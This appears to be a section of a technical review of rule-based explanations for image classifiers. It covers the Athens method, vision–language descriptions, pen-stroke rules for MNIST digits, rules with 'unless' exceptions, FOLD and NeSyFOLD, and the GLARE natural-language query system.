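The method also depends on cues that have names. It failed on "howler monkey", where the useful cues seemed to be subtle textures and shapes in dense foliage. It is slow too, taking about 15 seconds per attempt on two powerful AI processors (H100s). A search that used all 1,000 attempts would take over four hours for one class.

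### Descriptions written by vision–language models

The most laborious part of the Athens method is writing descriptions by hand. Liartis and colleagues left the automatic detection of objects and relations to future work. Researchers can now ask a vision–language model to describe them directly. OCCAM uses such a model to propose concepts, and UNBOX uses one to describe the pictures it generates in its search for biases such as those in Waterbirds.

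The obvious objection is that one black box would then explain another. Rudin's complaint that an explanation adds a second model to troubleshoot would apply with more force, because a strange rule could come from the classifier, the search or the model that wrote the descriptions. Being able to check the descriptions against the images partly answers this objection. We can look for a chair in an image without understanding how the model decided there was one. OCCAM keeps its outlines and edited images, so a user can check those too.

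Independent errors usually make a good rule look worse. A harder problem is that the two models may make the same mistakes, which can make a bad rule look better. Suppose both learned from similar photographs, and both label any tall shape in dry grass as a giraffe. The description then lists a giraffe in the same images that the classifier labels as giraffes. The rule "a giraffe" would get excellent scores, even though some of its matches contained only a tree.

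How often current models get such facts wrong is less clear than it should be. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four vision–language models classify images from a few labelled examples and explain each choice. The explanations ranged from ordinary prose to statements in description logic. Another language model rated them from 1 to 5, with 5 the best:

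| Form of the explanation | Free of invented details | Mentions all salient concepts | Uses specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 4.46 | 3.62 | 3.73 |
| List of features | 4.81 | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Features and if-then rules | 4.77 | 3.70 | 4.14 |
| Description logic | 4.40 | 2.31 | 2.85 |

Omissions were a bigger problem than inventions, especially in description logic. By the earlier arithmetic, omissions would mostly reduce the recall of long rules. But the scores for inventions are also below 5, and a few false facts are enough to make correct rules incorrect.

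We can't convert these ratings into the share of facts that were wrong or missing. The models also had to justify a label rather than describe everything in the image, and to list the fewest features that would support the label, so some omissions were deliberate. Three researchers rated 192 of the explanations, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the language model's on six of the nine qualities it scored.

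Asking the models for formal statements also made them worse at classification, with accuracy falling from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with description logic. Most of the fall came from Qwen3 VL 8B, a small model that dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. To guard against this, people building explanation datasets could have the model list the objects and attributes in plain words, then use an ordinary program to translate the list into logic.

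A model can also label an image correctly but describe it wrongly. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues saw a model name a flower's species correctly while miscounting its petals. A user should therefore check the facts that a rule depends on. For the giraffe rule, the user would check five attributes in each of 16 photographs, or 80 facts in all. The user should also check photographs outside the class that seem to lack only one of the five, because a wrong description could hide an exception to the rule.

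## Whether people can use the rules and their exceptions

Even if the classifier responds to the attributes in a rule, someone still has to read the rule and look through its exceptions. A rule that is easy to read may have many exceptions. In CLEVR-Hans3, the rule "a large cube" for class 1 has about 1,260, while the best general rule for class 3 includes two objects and has only two exceptions. Correct rules have no exceptions, but they can be long, and one for handwritten digits includes eight separate pen strokes.

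### Rules made of pen strokes

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Liartis and colleagues picked 250 test images by hand, some typical and some oddly drawn. They included the odd ones for variety and to see how digits the classifier got wrong would affect the rules. The classifier, a small example network, scored 99.2% on the full test set but only 73% on these images, so it misclassified about 68 of them.

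The stroke-detecting program recorded each line's direction (one of four), length (short, medium or long), the cells of a three-by-three grid it passed through, and the lines it crossed. The resulting rules are hard to follow as text, so the researchers drew them.

The rule with the best degree for 0 has six lines, and its drawing shows two upright curves that close into a loop. The rule with the best degree for 5 also has six lines, but the researchers found it hard to draw and judged it unusable. The table covers both rules and the best correct rule for each digit. The count of conditions excludes the statements that the image contains each line.

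| Rule | Lines | Conditions | Lines with both a direction and a location | Did the group draw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, correct and best by degree | 6 | 16 | 5 of 6 | yes |
| 1, correct | 2 | 9 | 2 of 2 | yes |
| 2, correct | 3 | 7 | 1 of 3 | no |
| 3, correct | 7 | 21 | 5 of 7 | yes |
| 4, correct | 3 | 12 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| 5, correct | 7 | 23 | 7 of 7 | yes |
| 5, best by degree | 6 | 13 | 2 of 6 | no |
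| 6, correct | 8 | 25 | 7 of 8 | yes |
| 7, correct | 2 | 11 | 2 of 2 | yes |
| 8, correct | 7 | 21 | 4 of 7 | no |
| 9, correct | 6 | 21 | 6 of 6 | yes |

The three rules the group could not draw have the lowest shares of lines with both a direction and a location. This fits the researchers' impression that directions and locations were essential for understanding a rule, while lengths and crossings mattered less. A rule's length doesn't explain which rules the group could draw, since they drew the longest one, for 6, but not the shortest, for 2.

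The two rules for 5 don't fit the view that general rules are easier to understand because they have fewer conditions. The general rule has 13 conditions and nobody could use it, while the correct rule has 23 and its drawing looks like a 5. Merging more images removed the locations that a reader needs to picture the digit. A reader can still picture a cube without knowing its colour, but learns very little from "a line at 45 degrees" without a location.

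Liartis and colleagues point out that drawing won't work for every subject. A rule can also be useful without a drawing. They found the rule for the digit 2 informative as text because it includes a long diagonal, which 2s and 7s share, and a line at the bottom right, which a typical 7 lacks.

### Mistakes among the matches of correct rules

The correct rule for 0 matches a 6 that the classifier labelled 0, so this 6 isn't an exception to the rule. The loop of the 6 reaches the top of the image, so its sides form the two upright curves in the rule. The correct rule for 5 matches four of the 31 images labelled 5, and one of the four is really a 3. Its upper part is squashed, which makes it look more like a 5.

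Obeying the rule for 5 does not show why the 3 was misclassified, though Liartis and colleagues write that, within their framework, it is misclassified because it obeys that rule. KGrules-H builds its rules from images in the positive set, and this 3 may have been one of the images it merged. The rule would then match the 3 whatever the classifier was responding to. People could still use the drawing to test the explanation, by stretching the top of the 3 and seeing whether the label changes.

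Mistakes like these are also rare among the matches. For the digits 2 to 9, the best correct rules match 39 of the 181 images that received those labels, and only five of the 39 (13%) are mistakes, compared with 27% in the whole set. Someone who reads one correct rule per digit therefore sees mostly images that were classified correctly. The full sets of correct rules covered every digit except 1 fairly well, but they are much longer.

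### The digit 1 and the missing "not"

The correct rule for 1 is easy to draw, with a long vertical line down the middle and a short slanted line crossing it near the bottom, but it matches only two of the 30 images labelled 1. Even a better search could not find a correct rule that covers a 1 drawn as a single stroke if another digit in the set contains the same stroke, because a query can't require that an image contain nothing else.

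The group defends the open-world assumption on the grounds that a doctor may overlook a symptom. This defence is weaker for these digits, because a program listed every line it could find, so we could reasonably read "no horizontal line" as "the program found no horizontal line". The program may have missed a faint stroke, but we can check that by looking at the image. The group plans to add "not" to its rules, and expects this to be much harder than adding "or" if the formal guarantees are to hold.

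### Exceptions without an explanation

In his review of the first version of the paper by Liartis and colleagues, Penaloza also objected that the exceptions are usually the cases people most want explained. The method explains the easy images but only labels the difficult ones as exceptions, and a bias could be hidden among them.

In April 2023, an anonymous reviewer of a later version raised the opposite concern, telling Liartis and colleagues that having no exceptions "sounds like overfitting". If a set of rules follows the classifier in every detail, it may become as opaque as the classifier itself. Both reviewers can be right. A rule should be allowed exceptions, and the user should learn something about them.

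In the published version, the researchers respond to Penaloza mainly by promising a systematic way of studying exceptions later. Their best evidence that exceptions can reveal biases is that the two exceptions in class 3 of CLEVR-Hans3 both contain a large grey cube. They found this by hand, but a program could search for a query that the exceptions match.

### Rules with "unless"

We can attach such a query to the original rule with the word "unless". In the five-image example, the class "another class" consists of image 1, which shows only a chair, and image 2, which shows only a horse. The best rule we had for it was "a horse", with a precision and a recall of 0.5. An "unless" rule does better:

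1. Start with a rule that has no conditions, so that every image goes in "another class". Its exceptions are images 3, 4 and 5.
2. Swap the roles, and look for a query that matches images 3, 4 and 5 but not 1 or 2. "A chair and an animal" does this.
3. Combine the two, so that every image goes in "another class" unless it contains a chair and an animal.

The combined rule matches exactly images 1 and 2, for a precision and a recall of 1, although no ordinary query can match this class. In symbols, with $q$ for the original query and $r$ for the query after "unless", the matches are

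$$\text{cert}(q, S) \setminus \text{cert}(r, S)$$

Without the open-world assumption, the rule treats an animal as absent when the description doesn't establish that one is present. If an annotator forgot the cat in image 4, the rule would put that image in the wrong class.

An "unless" clause helps only when the exceptions contain something that the correct matches lack. The rule "a chair" for "domestic animal" has one exception, image 1. To exclude it, we would need a query that matches image 1 but not the correct matches, images 3, 4 and 5. No such query exists, because those images all contain a chair too. Image 1 is an exception because it lacks an animal, so we can fix the rule by adding the condition "an animal".

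The clause can also remove correct matches. Suppose a rule has $k$ correct matches and $e$ exceptions, and the clause removes $b$ of the first and $a$ of the second. The new precision is

$$\frac{k - b}{(k - b) + (e - a)}$$

We can try this on a real classifier using the published counts for CLEVR-Hans3. The rule "a large cube and a large cylinder" for class 2 has 511 correct matches and 239 exceptions. Adding "unless it contains a large grey cube" removes 93 exceptions and no correct matches, since the classifier put all 93 images in class 1. Precision rises from 0.68 to 0.78, recall stays the same, and the rule now includes the planted cue.

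The same clause would be a poor addition to the general rule for class 3, because it would remove both exceptions but probably also dozens of correct matches. It is still worth showing the user what the exceptions have in common, but as a separate remark.

### Programs that learn exceptions

FOLD, an algorithm from *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018), learns rules of this form. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds conditions one at a time, as long as they help separate the positive examples from the negative ones. If some negative examples still match, it swaps the positive and negative examples and calls itself to learn a rule for the exceptions. FOLD requires exceptions to show a recognisable pattern, which distinguishes them from noise. It leaves outliers out of both the main rule and the exceptions.

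The swap can be repeated, so FOLD can learn exceptions to exceptions. For "domestic animal", we could start with "an animal", which wrongly matches image 2, the lone horse. Adding "unless it contains a horse" removes image 2 but also image 3, which shows a horse and a chair. A second "unless" clause brings image 3 back, giving "an animal, unless it contains a horse, unless it also contains a chair". This rule is exact, but "a chair and an animal" matches the same images and is far easier to read.

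NeSyFOLD applies FOLD-SE-M, a later member of this family, to image classifiers. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it runs the training images through a trained network and records whether each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to each image. FOLD-SE-M turns these records into rules with exceptions, and a labelling program replaces the filters with words. One rule classifies an image as "bedroom" if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. The paper reports that the method often reduces the size of the rules by more than 60% without losing accuracy or fidelity.

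Absence is less of a problem in NeSyFOLD than in the Athens method, because the table records whether each filter responded to each image. But "does not detect a sink" then describes the filter's response. The image may still contain a sink, and the filter may respond to something other than sinks. NeSyFOLD also needs access to the inside of the network, while the Athens method does not.

### What is known about readers

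An anonymous reviewer recommended rejecting the first version of the paper by Liartis and colleagues, partly because they promised intuitive and understandable queries but included no experiment to test this. The published experiments don't have participants either. The researchers say that a user would probably learn more from the general rule for class 3 than from the correct ones, but this is their own judgement.

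Liartis and colleagues cite a user study of decision trees that explain black-box classifiers (Confalonieri et al., 2021). They report that participants found the trees more understandable when the trees were built with the help of an ontology, a formal set of concepts and relations like the terminologies used here. The result supports using background knowledge in explanations, but it doesn't show how many conditions or exceptions a reader can handle. A hierarchy can also produce rules too general to be informative, such as "physical entity".

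Another option is to rewrite the rules in plain prose. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) had language models do this for rules mined from knowledge graphs and asked people to rate the results for correctness and clarity. This could help with a rule of 20 conditions about pen strokes. But clarity ratings can't show whether a reader has understood the classifier, since a clear sentence about an accidental pattern would score well.

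A more direct test would use CLEVR-Hans3, where the planted cue is known. One group of people would get the correct rules, and another would get the general rules with their exceptions. Both groups would then predict the classifier's labels for new images and say which attribute it wrongly relies on. Recording the time they took would show how much the exceptions slow people down. The mushroom table would be a poor choice for this test, because the classifier makes no mistakes there and people could predict its labels from what they already know about mushrooms.

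Penaloza raised the related difficulty that people usually want to understand the label of a new case, and new cases come without descriptions. This matters less for photographs than for coughs, because a reader can see whether a photograph contains a giraffe. But few readers could tell from an image of a digit which lines the stroke detector would find.

### Asking questions instead of reading rules

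Vasu and Mangannavar think that users rarely need a complete summary of a classifier. They usually have a particular question, such as whether the classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves. With GLARE, a user types the question in plain English, and a language model translates it into an SQL database query. The system runs the query on the stored explanations and returns a short answer with statistics and example images.

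The main version uses Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model released in 2024. Vasu and Mangannavar trained it on 50,000 artificial pairs of questions and SQL queries, which they generated from 24 templates. They then compared the results of its queries with those of the correct queries:

| Test | Questions | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same templates | 500 | 95.2% |
| The same kinds of question about another dataset | 500 | 89.6% |
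| Questions with spelling errors | 275 | 79.6% |
| Questions with words left out | 303 | 42.6% |
| Unfamiliar phrasings of familiar questions | 182 | 45.1% |
| Questions that need new kinds of SQL | 118 | 19.5% |

The training was worthwhile, since a program with hand-written patterns got 74.4% on the first test and the same model without training got 0.2%. But real users will not phrase their questions like the templates. The trained model got only 12% of informally worded questions right, and none of those with comparisons or double negatives. Even on the first test, it got only 49% on one type of question about combinations of objects, the type closest to what the Athens rules describe.

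The wrong answers are hard to notice. Across the last two tests, 99.3% of the queries ran without an error, but only 35% returned the correct result. When the model can't express a question as a query, it tends to produce the closest one it can. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but the user gets a fluent answer to a different question, and an error message would be safer. A newer or larger model might make fewer such mistakes.

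A correct answer can also mislead. In the published example, a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, and GLARE answers that walls do so 80% of the time. That percentage is based on 12 of 15 images, but the answer leaves out the count. It also reads like a fact about living rooms, although it comes from a database of explanations.

Vasu and Mangannavar conclude that the system makes global explanations substantially more accessible and usable. Their tests measure the accuracy of the translation into SQL and don't involve users, so they haven't yet shown this. The idea would suit exceptions well, though, because a user could ask which images break a rule and what those images have in common instead of reading through all the exceptions.

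### Choosing which rules to show

Users without a particular question still need a short selection of rules. Showing the best rule by each score, as Liartis and colleagues did for CLEVR-Hans3 and the photographs, gives at most three rules per class, but none of the scores measures readability. The best rule by degree for the digit 5 was unusable, and the best rule by recall often has almost no conditions.

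Their greedy selection of correct rules covers more of the class, but it can give people a lot to read. With 4,000 mushrooms, it produced ten rules with about 142 conditions in total, while RuleMatrix used about ten conditions at the same fidelity.

Limiting the length of rules may not remove the unusable ones. Liartis and colleagues set such a limit in their 2021 method, and called it imperative to keep the number of letters small because people have to read the queries. But on the digits, a limit of six lines would have kept the unusable rule for 5 and removed the one that looks like a 5. Dervakos and colleagues suggest a minimum number of matches, mainly to save computing time. A minimum of three would remove the correct rule for 1, which is readable but describes hardly anything.

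The group suggests giving some terms more weight than others. Experts could rate how much each term helps understanding, or users could name the terms they want to see. On the digits, a preference for lines with both a direction and a location would have picked the right rule for 5. A program can apply the weights without testing every rule on people, but someone has to work them out for each new vocabulary.

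We could also let the greedy procedure accept exceptions at a price. At each step it would add the rule with the highest value of

$$\text{new correct matches} - w \times \text{new exceptions}$$

and stop when no rule has a positive value. If $w$ is very large, only correct rules qualify. For class 2 of CLEVR-Hans3, with $w = 1$, the published rule "a metal cube and a small metal object" scores about 725 and the class definition 722, which is practically a tie. With $w = 2$, the definition wins by 708 to about 445. The procedure would then add "a large cube and a large cylinder", with a score of 33, and so arrive at the pair of rules that described the class best. This assumes that the search has found both rules, which KGrules-H may not do. A sensible value for $w$ depends on how long a reader needs to examine one exception, and a user study could measure that.
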